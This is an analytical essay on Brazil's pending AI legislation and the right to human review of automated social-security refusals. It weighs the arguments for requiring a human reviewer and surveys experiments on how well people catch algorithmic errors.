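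The government's bill would affect human review indirectly, through the list of high-risk systems. The lawyers' institute IAB (2026) reproduces clauses from a text that appears to be this bill, sent to Congress as Message 1.845. These clauses would let a coordinating body require the sector authorities and the ANPD to consider updating the list. If regulators narrowed the list's social security entry, some claimants would lose the right to human review in the Senate's bill without any change to Article 6.

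The Chamber then postponed its vote twice. On 9 June 2026, Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta would wait for an agreement with the Senate. Ribeiro was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. By mid-July the Chamber had put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

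The elections have passed, but deputies had not voted on the AI bill by early December. On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described it as under discussion with 37 other proposals attached. It was still in the Chamber on 5 November, when Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, reviewed what it would require AI developers to pay news publishers. The dispute over those payments has little to do with pensions, but it can hold up the whole bill. In early December the Chamber did pass another digital bill, on competition in digital markets, which Vilanova (2026), in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, reports is now on its way to the Senate. If the current deputies don't vote on the AI bill before their term ends, it will pass to the Chamber that takes office in February 2027.

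Motta has a practical reason to seek agreement first. Senators can reject the Chamber's amendments, so deputies acting alone cannot strengthen the right to human review and can remove it only by rejecting the bill.

The president could still veto human review and leave the more general right to request a review, much as happened to the LGPD in 2019. A partial veto has to strike out a complete article, paragraph, item or sub-item, and human review has its own item in Article 6 of the Senate text. Article 23 would still guarantee review by a public official unless the president struck out that item as well. If the drafters put the word "human" inside the general right, a president would have to veto the whole right to remove it.

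### Narrower bills and city rules

Several newer bills deal with part of the subject, including Bill 728/2026 and Bill 846/2026, which concern AI in public administration. Senator Marcio Bittar's Bill 846 would create an AI governance law for the public sector. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 846, de 2026* (2026) lists it as awaiting referral to a committee after its publication on 2 March. A separate law for government could avoid the disputes over copyright and platforms that surround Bill 2338. It could also specify what a benefits official must check, which is difficult in a law that also covers self-driving cars and hospitals. But if two general laws defined AI or review differently, agencies could choose which definition to rely on.

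A bill on the rights of consumers who use AI has gone further. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that a congressional science and technology committee approved it in June. The bill includes a right to human review of automated decisions, the deletion of data and audits against algorithmic discrimination. Mann (2026), in *Brazil Advances AI Consumer Protection Rules With Real Teeth*, describes these as duties on firms, which would also have to disclose that they use AI.

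The consumer bill would do little for de Brito, since someone claiming a statutory pension is not normally a customer of INSS. It might help people turned down by a bank or phone company, including some who would lose out because the Senate limited human review to high-risk systems. If Congress passed this bill but not Bill 2338, Brazil could have a clearer right to a human reviewer for a refused phone contract than for a refused pension.

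On 4 November 2026 a Senate committee approved a bill by Senator Jader Barbalho on AI, sensors and drones in environmental protection. According to Senado Notícias' *Avança projeto que prevê uso de IA e drones na proteção ambiental* (2026), the bill requires human supervision of decisions with legal effects and now goes to the environment committee. A satellite alert about possible deforestation could go out automatically, but a fine would need human supervision. The threshold is easy to apply here because a fine plainly changes someone's legal position. Whether an official must examine each fine depends on what counts as supervision.

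Cities including Porto Alegre and Campinas have also drafted texts. These cannot solve the INSS problem, because a city cannot tell a federal agency how to decide pensions. But a city may organise its own administration, so a municipal rule could still affect decisions on school places, local assistance or parking fines. A rule about how city officials decide would be legally safer than a data protection law, because since 2022 the constitution has given the federal government exclusive power to legislate on personal data. For example, a city could require its staff to review every refused nursery place and see what this costs before Congress settles the national rule.

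### De Brito's claim under the Senate text

If the Senate text had been fully in force when de Brito applied for her pension in February 2025, she would have had a better claim to a human reviewer than she has under the LGPD. That claim would still have depended on several conditions.

INSS would have to have used an AI system, which Article 4 of the Senate text defines as a machine-based system that infers from data how to generate results such as predictions or decisions. A script that compares a database entry for sex with a fixed pension age may not infer anything. Pacheco's definition gave claimants a better argument because it expressly mentioned logic and knowledge representation as well as machine learning, but it also required inference. De Brito could point out that INSS also uses machine learning to find new kinds of claim to automate, and argue that the whole platform is one system.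 INSS could reply that the machine-learning part was not used on her claim. If INSS won, she would have only the weaker right in the LGPD.

If the platform did count as AI, it would probably be high-risk. Article 14 covers systems that assess access to essential services and eligibility for social security. It excludes technology that does not influence the result and systems that only perform a narrow procedural task. Software that refuses a claim on its own fits neither exclusion, although a tool that only sorts incoming documents might. An agency that disagrees with the high-risk label can petition the authority for its sector. For INSS, that authority might be the social security ministry, which supervises INSS, so the claimant would have reason to doubt the ministry's independence.

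INSS would have to use recognisable standard symbols to tell de Brito that she was dealing with an automated system. A symbol could help someone who cannot read, if somebody has explained what it means. INSS would also have to describe, in clear and accessible terms, how she could exercise her rights.

None of this would stop the refusal, because the Senate text does not require an official to approve it first, and the supervision duty in Article 8 concerns the system as a whole. A supervisor might notice if the software began to refuse every woman aged 55, but would probably miss one woman refused because a database lists her as a man.

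De Brito or her daughter would then have to act. She could ask for a free explanation in simple language. A useful explanation would be that INSS had treated her as a man and therefore applied a minimum age of 60. Saying only that she "did not meet the age requirement" would help much less, because she knew she was 55 and might conclude that she had misunderstood the law. The regulator would decide how long INSS could take to respond.

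She could next demand human review under Articles 6 and 23. INSS might invoke the qualifier in Article 6 and argue that it receives too many claims. Her argument is stronger under Article 23, because its rule for public bodies has no such qualifier and covers any decision by a high-risk system that significantly affects her interests, as the refusal of a pension surely does.

The workload does not give INSS a strong argument either. Its software refused 280,231 claims in the first half of 2025. If every claimant asked for a review and each review took ten minutes, officials would spend about 46,700 hours on them. That would require 47 full-time reviewers, at roughly 1,000 working hours per person in half a year. At half an hour per case, INSS would need about 140. This is a real burden, but not obviously disproportionate for an agency that decides pensions for a whole country, and many people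 would not ask for a review.

A person would therefore probably look at de Brito's claim. In Brazilian administrative law, a "competent" official is one with legal authority over the matter, so the reviewer should have the power to change the outcome. That authority does not guarantee skill, and Articles 6 and 23 do not specify what the reviewer must read, how long the review should take or whether the reviewer must give separate reasons. A reviewer who never opened her identity document would probably confirm the refusal, and INSS could still claim that it had provided human review.

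If that happened, she could complain to the competent administrative body or go to court. Article 11 also allows collective claims, so if the same database error affected many women, one case might force INSS to reopen all their files.

Article 23 gives public bodies a "reasonable" period to adapt high-risk systems that they already use when the law is published, and the competent authority decides how long that period is. INSS's platform is such a system. Even if the Chamber passed the Senate text, someone in de Brito's position might have to wait for a regulation before she could rely on Article 23.

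## Arguments for and against requiring a human

Even if the Senate's bill is read favourably, the official who looked at Josélia de Brito's claim might have confirmed the refusal. Whether human review is still worth requiring depends on its purpose. Supporters give four reasons for it: a person can catch mistakes, treat unusual cases fairly, give the claimant a hearing, and be held responsible for the result. Each reason has different weaknesses, and an official who serves one purpose well may be useless for another.

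### Accuracy

1. Automated systems make mistakes.
2. People who look at a case can recognise those mistakes.
3. People who correct mistakes make fewer new ones.
4. So human review reduces the number of wrong decisions.

The first premise is sound. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, the best-known critique of the idea, opens with a case much like de Brito's. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when a conscientious official looked into it. Such stories are weaker evidence for the second premise, because people tell them when the review worked, and few hear about cases where an official read the file and wrongly confirmed the decision.

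Green sorts the 41 policies in his survey into three groups. Twenty restrict decisions made by software alone, fourteen rely on officials' discretion to depart from the output, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He first argues that people cannot reliably do the job under any of the three. Agencies usually adopt a system because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its errors, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. This reasoning fits predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, better than checks of fact. Any official holding de Brito's identity document can see that she is a woman.

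The third premise is easy to overlook. Review lowers the total number of errors only if reviewers reverse more wrong refusals than correct ones. This means that *e* × *c* must be greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*, where *e* is the share of refusals that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong refusals that reviewers reverse, and *w* is the share of correct refusals that they reverse.

More accurate software makes human review harder to justify as a way to reduce errors, even if the reviewers are just as good. Suppose software issues 1,000 refusals, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers reverse 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. They fix 60 errors and create 45, so the total falls from 100 to 85. If only 20 refusals were wrong, the same reviewers would fix 12 errors and create 49, and the total would rise from 20 to 57.

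That sum treats all errors as equally bad. In the second case, 12 people get a pension they are entitled to and 49 get one they are not entitled to. The trade is worth making if a wrongful denial is more than about four times as bad as a wrongful grant, which is plausible when the claimant has no other income. Huq warns that a benefit paid to the wrong person could have gone to someone in need. His point is strongest for a rationed benefit such as housing. A statutory pension has no fixed number of places, so whoever funds the system bears the cost of a wrongful grant, rather than the next claimant.

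A review limited to refusals also cannot turn a valid claim into a refusal. Huq replies that people with bad claims will ask for review too, and that reviewers cannot easily tell them from people with good ones. Telling them apart is hard if the evidence is the claimant's own account of twenty years on a farm, but much easier if it is an identity card.

### Individual justice

A program that never misapplied a rule could still treat someone unjustly, if the rule did not fit the case.

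1. General rules leave out facts that matter for some people.
2. A just decision takes those facts into account.
3. Only human judgment can weigh facts that the rule-makers did not foresee.
4. So a human should be able to decide the case.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, by which he means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. His earlier paper *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) explains why a more detailed model does not achieve this. Once the designers have chosen the features and trained the model, everyone with the same features gets the same result. Adding features makes the groups of people who share a result smaller, but each person's result is still based on data about others.

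The second premise needs a limit, because officials are not always allowed to act on the facts they notice. An INSS official would break the law by granting a rural pension to a woman of 54, who is under the minimum age, because she had led a hard life. Huq argues that where the law fixes the relevant facts in advance, as it often does for benefits, a claimant's unexpected reasons cannot change the outcome, so a reviewer has little to add. But fixing the conditions does not settle what counts as proof of them. The law sets the age and years of work for a rural pension, but someone has to decide whether a neighbour's statement and an old union card are enough to show that a woman worked the land.

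In practice, officials may also individualise decisions less than this argument assumes. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. A person who decides hundreds of similar cases may well settle into a routine. But a model can predict most of a judge's decisions and still miss the few in which the judge noticed something unusual, which are the ones this argument concerns.

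The word "only" in the third premise has become harder to defend, because a language model can read a claimant's letter and respond to a reason that nobody programmed in. Huq was writing about systems that classify people by a set of features, and INSS's automatic refusals are cruder than that. On Binns's definition, the model would still be generalising from earlier material, but an experienced official has learned from earlier cases too, and the difference isn't obvious. One possibility is that an official can decide that a rule has failed in a particular case and take responsibility for the exception. If so, individual justice depends partly on accountability.

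Solove and Matsumi (2024) accept much of the case for human judgment but doubt that review delivers it. They argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and that automated decisions rely too heavily on quantifiable information. But they add that people often perform badly when they review algorithmic output. If so, officials may do more for individual justice when they start from the claimant's letter than when they start from the system's refusal.

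### Dignity and voice

1. The state owes people a hearing when it makes a serious decision against them.
2. A hearing requires someone who can understand what they say and answer it.
3. Software cannot do this.
4. So the state owes them a human.

There is some evidence that people feel this way. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experiments on how people judge the justice of algorithmic decisions. Participants' concerns included arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity. But they appeared to use much the same standards of justice as people apply to human decisions, and thinking about the automation sometimes eased their concerns.

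A widespread preference for human review does not establish a right to it, and the preference may not last. Huq suggests that the demand for a human may be little more than an "aesthetic preference" about how people deal with the state. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a comment on his article, says the public may eventually call for decisions by AI instead.

Huq also argues that automated decisions can sometimes protect dignity better than human ones. Someone who claims a benefit in person may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger, who may judge her hastily or dislike her. An impersonal system could spare her that. He offers this as a possibility, and his evidence is thin, mostly the experience of people who find it easier to talk to a therapy chatbot because they don't feel judged. But it is a good reason not to make everyone deal with a human. Review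 on request avoids the problem, since people who prefer an automated decision don't have to ask for review.

As for the third premise, software can now hold a conversation, but people dispute whether it understands what they tell it, and a benefits law can hardly settle that. A more practical test is whether anything the claimant says could change the result. A claimant gets no hearing from a chatbot that can explain a refusal but can't reopen it, or from an official who can only read the decision aloud.

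This argument supports a different kind of review than the accuracy argument does. An official who carefully checks a file before the refusal goes out may prevent a mistake, but the claimant never speaks to that official and may not know the official exists. To give de Brito a hearing, INSS would have had to let her talk to someone, by telephone or at a local office, since she cannot read the app's messages.

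### Accountability and blame

1. The state must give reasons for decisions against people, and someone must answer for them.
2. Software cannot answer for a decision.
3. An official who makes or reviews the decision can.
4. So every such decision needs an official.

Huq questions the first premise. He points out that the US Supreme Court refuses most appeals without explanation, and that legislatures change people's lives without giving adequate reasons. He adds that automated decisions do have reasons, which the designers supplied when they chose the data and the goal. The first point hardly matters for a refused benefit in Brazil, because the administrative procedure act already requires reasons. The second point is only a partial answer, because the designers can explain why the system applies a minimum age of 60 to men, but not why it treated de Brito as a man.

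The third premise is the weak one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology instead, because the nearest operator takes the blame for something he or she barely controlled.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. It started when filters clogged, after managers had ignored repeated trouble with them. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, got it wrong and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. American news reports similarly focused on the pilots after an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors. Airbus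 knew about the fault and had begun replacing the sensors on that model, but had not yet replaced them on that aircraft.

The operator does not always get the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and months of investigation had identified the cause before the press reported it. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after highly publicised accidents, and a refused pension rarely gets that much publicity. With benefits, it may be more likely that nobody is blamed until a journalist finds a pattern, and the agency can then name the official who signed.

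Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, but officials can lose their careers even where the state pays the damages. Personal responsibility under the CGU's new ordinance is fair to an auditor with time to investigate, but would be unfair to someone with 96 seconds per file. An essay on AIhub describes a less visible burden on staff, who constantly correct the system's mistakes before they cause harm, while others credit the AI with the resulting reliability.

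Green's second criticism is that human oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for its objectivity and precision, then answered critics by saying it was only a second opinion. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score has no use if it is not allowed to change any decision.

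Officials in these cases used human oversight as a defence, but that does not show that the agencies would have given up their systems without it. Brazil's experience suggests otherwise, since INSS automated its refusals on a large scale after the 2019 veto removed any general promise of a human reviewer. The criticism is stronger against a law that relies on human review alone than against one that also requires the agency to prove that its system works.

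Green proposes making agency leaders answer for the systems they adopt. A law could name the director who approved the software as responsible for all its decisions. That director would then have to answer for the refusal of de Brito's claim even if no official had read it. So the accountability argument supports holding a named official with real control responsible more clearly than it supports human review of every file.

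### Cost, delay and unequal treatment

Reviewers cost money and take time from other work. INSS might need 47 to 140 people to review every automatic refusal, and they could instead decide the claims that the software already passes to officials. If INSS moved them from that work, claimants with complicated cases would wait longer while officials reviewed refusals, many of them correct.

If a human must approve only refusals in advance, automatic grants stay quick, but some refused claimants wait longer to learn that they need to appeal or find better documents. Huq borrows the phrase "undue process" to describe extra procedure that leaves the people it is meant to protect worse off overall.

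Human reviewers can also treat similar people differently. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very elementary algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies also found wider racial gaps. Huq takes this as a warning about adding discretion to a rule. The warning applies to reviewers who weigh evidence of disability or farm work, but hardly to one who checks whether a woman is 55, because that check leaves far less discretion than sentencing does.

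Human review can also lead to unequal treatment because some people are more likely to request it. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives a hypothetical case in which mostly wealthy parents contest their children's correct low grades, and reviewers mistakenly raise some of them. The total number of errors rises, and the people who benefit were already better off. Binns considers uneven human judgment one of the main problems for his own position, since individual justice for only some people creates a new inequality.

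An agency can reduce this problem by reviewing cases without waiting for requests, and it can have two officials examine some of the same files to see how often they disagree. Both measures cost more. The comparison with software should also take into account that a program can be consistently wrong, misreading an ambiguous answer in the same way for everyone who gives it.

### A right to a better machine

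Huq concludes that people should have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves most of the detail to later work. His proposal covers only decisions by the state, and he would not let machines make decisions that involve ethical judgment or for which there is too little data.

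His main reason is that repairing a system helps more people than repairing one decision. For example, a reviewer could have rescued the claim of the 11-year-old whose representative chose "child over 21", but a clearer question on the form would help every later child whose representative might make the same mistake. If review uses up the money for testing and redesign, it may keep a bad system in use.

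The proposal offers less to a person the system has already wronged. Huq thinks it matters whether a flawed system classified Catherine Taylor, not whether it made an error in her case. He compares this with criminal trials, where the reasonable doubt standard allows for some wrongful convictions. But convicted people can appeal. A pension is also a legal entitlement, so INSS breaks the law when it refuses someone who meets the conditions, however accurate its decisions are on average. And de Brito could prove her own sex far more easily than a fault in the whole system, which would require data that only the agency has.

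Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems. The right would be modelled on due process but adapted to large numbers of decisions. They study procedures that already handle disputes in bulk, such as those for credit card charges and for copyrighted material online. A right to contest focuses more on what the claimant can challenge than on who decides. For de Brito, the chance to see the entry "male", dispute it and get an answer would have been more useful than a human reviewer who saw only the system's output.

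Individual challenges can also help repair the system. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, on contestability in government AI, notes that one challenge can uncover systemic errors. If ten women successfully dispute the same wrong entry, the agency has good reason to check the database. Huq concedes that individual reviews, alongside audits, might help diagnose problems. They can do so only if the agency records why reviewers reverse decisions and someone reads the records.

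Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price also reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a human can play several roles in an automated system, and that lawmakers should decide which one they want. This somewhat weakens Green's first criticism, which is mostly about catching errors. A local official who listens well might give de Brito a proper hearing and still be bad at finding faults in databases. But lawmakers still need to specify the role in advance, because an agency that can choose it afterwards will always be able to name one that its reviewers perform.

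### What error rates can settle

If good studies found that reviewers of benefit refusals create more errors than they remove, supporters of review would have to drop the accuracy argument for that task, unless they could show that preventing wrongful denials was worth the extra wrongful grants. They could still argue from dignity, because people can be entitled to a hearing even if it does not improve the average result. But few would defend review on that ground regardless of its drawbacks, which would include the extra errors.

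Individual justice is harder to test in this way. Researchers need a correct answer to score reviewers against, and they often take it from the rule or from a later outcome. If a reviewer makes a justified exception to the rule, a study that uses the rule as its answer key will count the exception as an error. A low score could mean that reviewers are careless or that they are making the justified exceptions Binns hopes for, and someone would have to read the case files to tell which.

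| Argument | If reviewers add more errors than they remove | If the software almost never erred | Other evidence that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fails, unless wrongful denials count for much more | Fails in most cases | How bad each kind of error is |
| Individual justice | Weakened, if the study can recognise justified exceptions | Survives where the law leaves room for judgment | Whether reviewers notice unusual facts |
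| Dignity and voice | Survives, at a higher cost | Survives | Whether claimants can speak to someone who can change the result |
| Accountability | Survives, if the official has real control | Survives | Who can change the system, and who takes the blame |

An agency can estimate how often its software wrongly refuses people by having experts re-examine a random sample of refusals. Measuring how many errors ordinary reviewers catch and how many they add is harder, because it requires cases whose correct answers are known but hidden from the reviewers. Researchers can set this up in an experiment.

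## Experiments on whether people catch algorithmic errors

People who see an algorithm's advice usually do better than people working alone, but when the advice is wrong, they often do worse than they would have without it. The newest experiments have tested this with benefits caseworkers and with advice that looks like a chatbot's.

### How researchers plant and score errors

Researchers randomly assign officials to decide the same cases with or without a machine's recommendation, and they deliberately make the recommendation wrong in some cases. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the two groups' answers should come from the recommendation. An agency can rarely measure this effect from its own files, because nobody knows for certain which refusals were wrong, and no official decides the same claim without seeing the software's output.

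Suppose researchers give officials 40 pension claims that software recommends refusing, and 10 of the recommendations are wrong. The average official might score as follows.

| Who decides | Valid claims granted (of 10) | Invalid claims granted (of 30) | Correct decisions (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Officials without the recommendation | 7 | 6 | 31 |
| Officials who see the recommendation | 4 | 2 | 32 |

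Seeing the software's recommendation made officials more accurate overall but worse at catching its wrong refusals. Officials who saw it caught four of the ten wrong refusals and reversed about 7% of the correct ones, leaving eight errors where the software alone made ten. Officials who did not see it granted seven of those ten valid claims but made more errors in total.

The catch rate means little without the rate of wrong reversals. Deciding each refusal by coin toss would catch, on average, five of the ten errors, more than officials caught when they saw the recommendation and read the files. It would also grant 15 invalid claims.

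A lawmaker deciding whether to add a reviewer to existing software should compare officials who see its output with the software alone. An agency deciding whether to buy the software should instead compare officials who see its output with officials working unaided.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, ran the recent experiment that most closely resembles work in a benefits office. The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits but do not decide the claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food assistance programme, such as whether a client may deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Experts who had audited SNAP decisions checked the answers. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's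 suggestion for each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance, so they could set the share of correct ones anywhere from 53% to 100%.

The chatbot raised average accuracy from 49% to 70%. To isolate the effect of wrong suggestions, the researchers looked at the 35 questions where at least some participants had received one.

| Questions | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
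|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Only four of these questions were easy, so the figures for them are rough. These figures are still the most worrying in the table, because most caseworkers could have answered the easy questions correctly without help.

The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Those whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate scored only 76%. The caseworkers could not tell how accurate their chatbot was, since the correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04.

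If these caseworkers had the final say over the chatbot's answers to the 35 questions, they would correct about 19% of its wrong answers and change 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, their review would reduce errors only if the chatbot was wrong more than about 59% of the time.

That probably underestimates human review. Caseworkers in the experiment had four or five options, so they could reject a wrong answer and still pick another wrong one, whereas an official who rejects a wrongful denial has found the right result. The researchers also asked participants not to look anything up, and participants typically spent less than 40 seconds on a question. A reviewer with the file, the rules and half an hour should do better, though an official who signs 300 refusals a day might not.

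Health professionals show a similar pattern. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 participants were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

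### When a person improves on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment scored people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people or AI alone, whichever did better. For decisions between fixed options, such as granting or refusing a claim, the combination scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two.

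These averages combine cases where people were better than the AI, in which the combination beat both by 0.46, with cases where the AI was better, in which the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. One of the pooled papers shows this difference across tasks that used the same screen layout and the same AI accuracy, 73%. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to let the AI decide. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine.

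By that logic, human review of benefits should work best where officials know something the software does not, such as what Josélia de Brito's identity document says. Officials who use the same ten data points as the software to guess which pensioners are frauds are probably closer to the hotel-review case.

Generative AI has not changed the overall result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear. By 26 October it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.35. The second comparison is closer to a lawmaker's question, but only 171 of the results allow it. The analysis also excludes rule-based decision aids, so it provides no direct evidence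 on software that applies a fixed pension age. It combines gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, although only accuracy matters much to someone wrongly refused a pension.

A field trial in US child protection gives the best evidence that people can improve on an algorithm. In one county, teams of social workers decide which reported families to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly chose the families for which the teams could also consult an algorithm's risk score from 1 to 20. Among the 4,681 children in the trial, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower in the group with the score than in the group without it.

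The teams investigated about as many families as before, and no more of the high-scoring ones, so they did not get this result by obeying the score. They became better at picking out the children in danger. Their notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of searching a family's history, so they could think about what the caller had just reported. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the teams who used it, but they couldn't test this because the law and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided. They also planted no errors, so the trial can't show how often workers noticed a misleading score.

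Still, the conditions were unusually good for human judgment. The tool gave the workers a number to consider rather than a decision to approve. They also had the caller's report, which the algorithm did not use, and about five people discussed each family.

### Bias and selective adherence

People may catch algorithmic errors about some groups more often than others, and average accuracy can hide this. In online experiments published in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial. Participants who saw a risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they used it unevenly, raising their risk predictions for Black defendants and lowering them for white ones. Grimon and Mills doubt that such online experiments apply to complex social policy, but studies with professionals have since raised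 similar concerns.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether overseers stop a discriminatory system. In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had performed well. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

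The professionals followed the two systems equally. They favoured women without AI, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women and Italians with the generic AI. They took on the generic AI's bias even though they ignored much of the advice they were given. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

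Money may explain part of this, since most participants would have earned more by always following either system and were not paid to be fair, though employers also reward performance. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

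Gaudeul and colleagues also cite three earlier Dutch experiments in which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence. Participants received a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Neither the 605 people in the first experiment nor the 904 in the second followed an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. In the second experiment, however, people were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This effect did not differ significantly between algorithmic and expert predictions.

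The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which exposed the authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm. The two researchers think the scandal had made officials more alert to bias, and if so, that alertness may fade.

In these experiments, finding no automation bias means that people trusted a machine no more than they trusted a human expert who gave the same bad advice. They may still have missed the errors. The Joint Research Centre's results on selective adherence are also ambiguous. The professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, but those preferences influenced their choices just as much when they had no AI.

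### Which remedies help

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. This suggests an agency could reduce it, and researchers have tried several ways to do so.

The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from an AI that explained itself. This does not show that they caught more errors, because a persuasive explanation can raise the average score by getting people to accept more advice, right or wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out. Unlike a list of the weights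 in a fraud model, a refusal that states "recorded sex: male" would meet this condition, since an official can compare it with an identity card in seconds.

The evidence that training helps is weaker. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found less automation bias at the academy, which it links to training in decision-making and AI. But people who enter a military academy differ from the public in many other ways.

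Professional experience helps somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

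Experience with the system itself may not help people catch its errors. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a group of experimenters report that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even when they were told how the algorithm worked.

Warnings have done little so far. The Joint Research Centre warned participants using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as much as other participants followed the fair AI. Gosciak and colleagues add that a warning can make people distrust correct suggestions too.

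Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept the advice, for example by having them commit to an answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and colleagues, 2021) tested three such designs on 199 people and found that they reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, especially among people who enjoy hard thinking. *AI Watchdog* reports a later study with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026), on the roles people give to language models, notes that some studies have found more automation bias with forcing designs. An agency could still try hiding the software's refusal until the reviewer has formed a view, but it should measure the result before relying on it.

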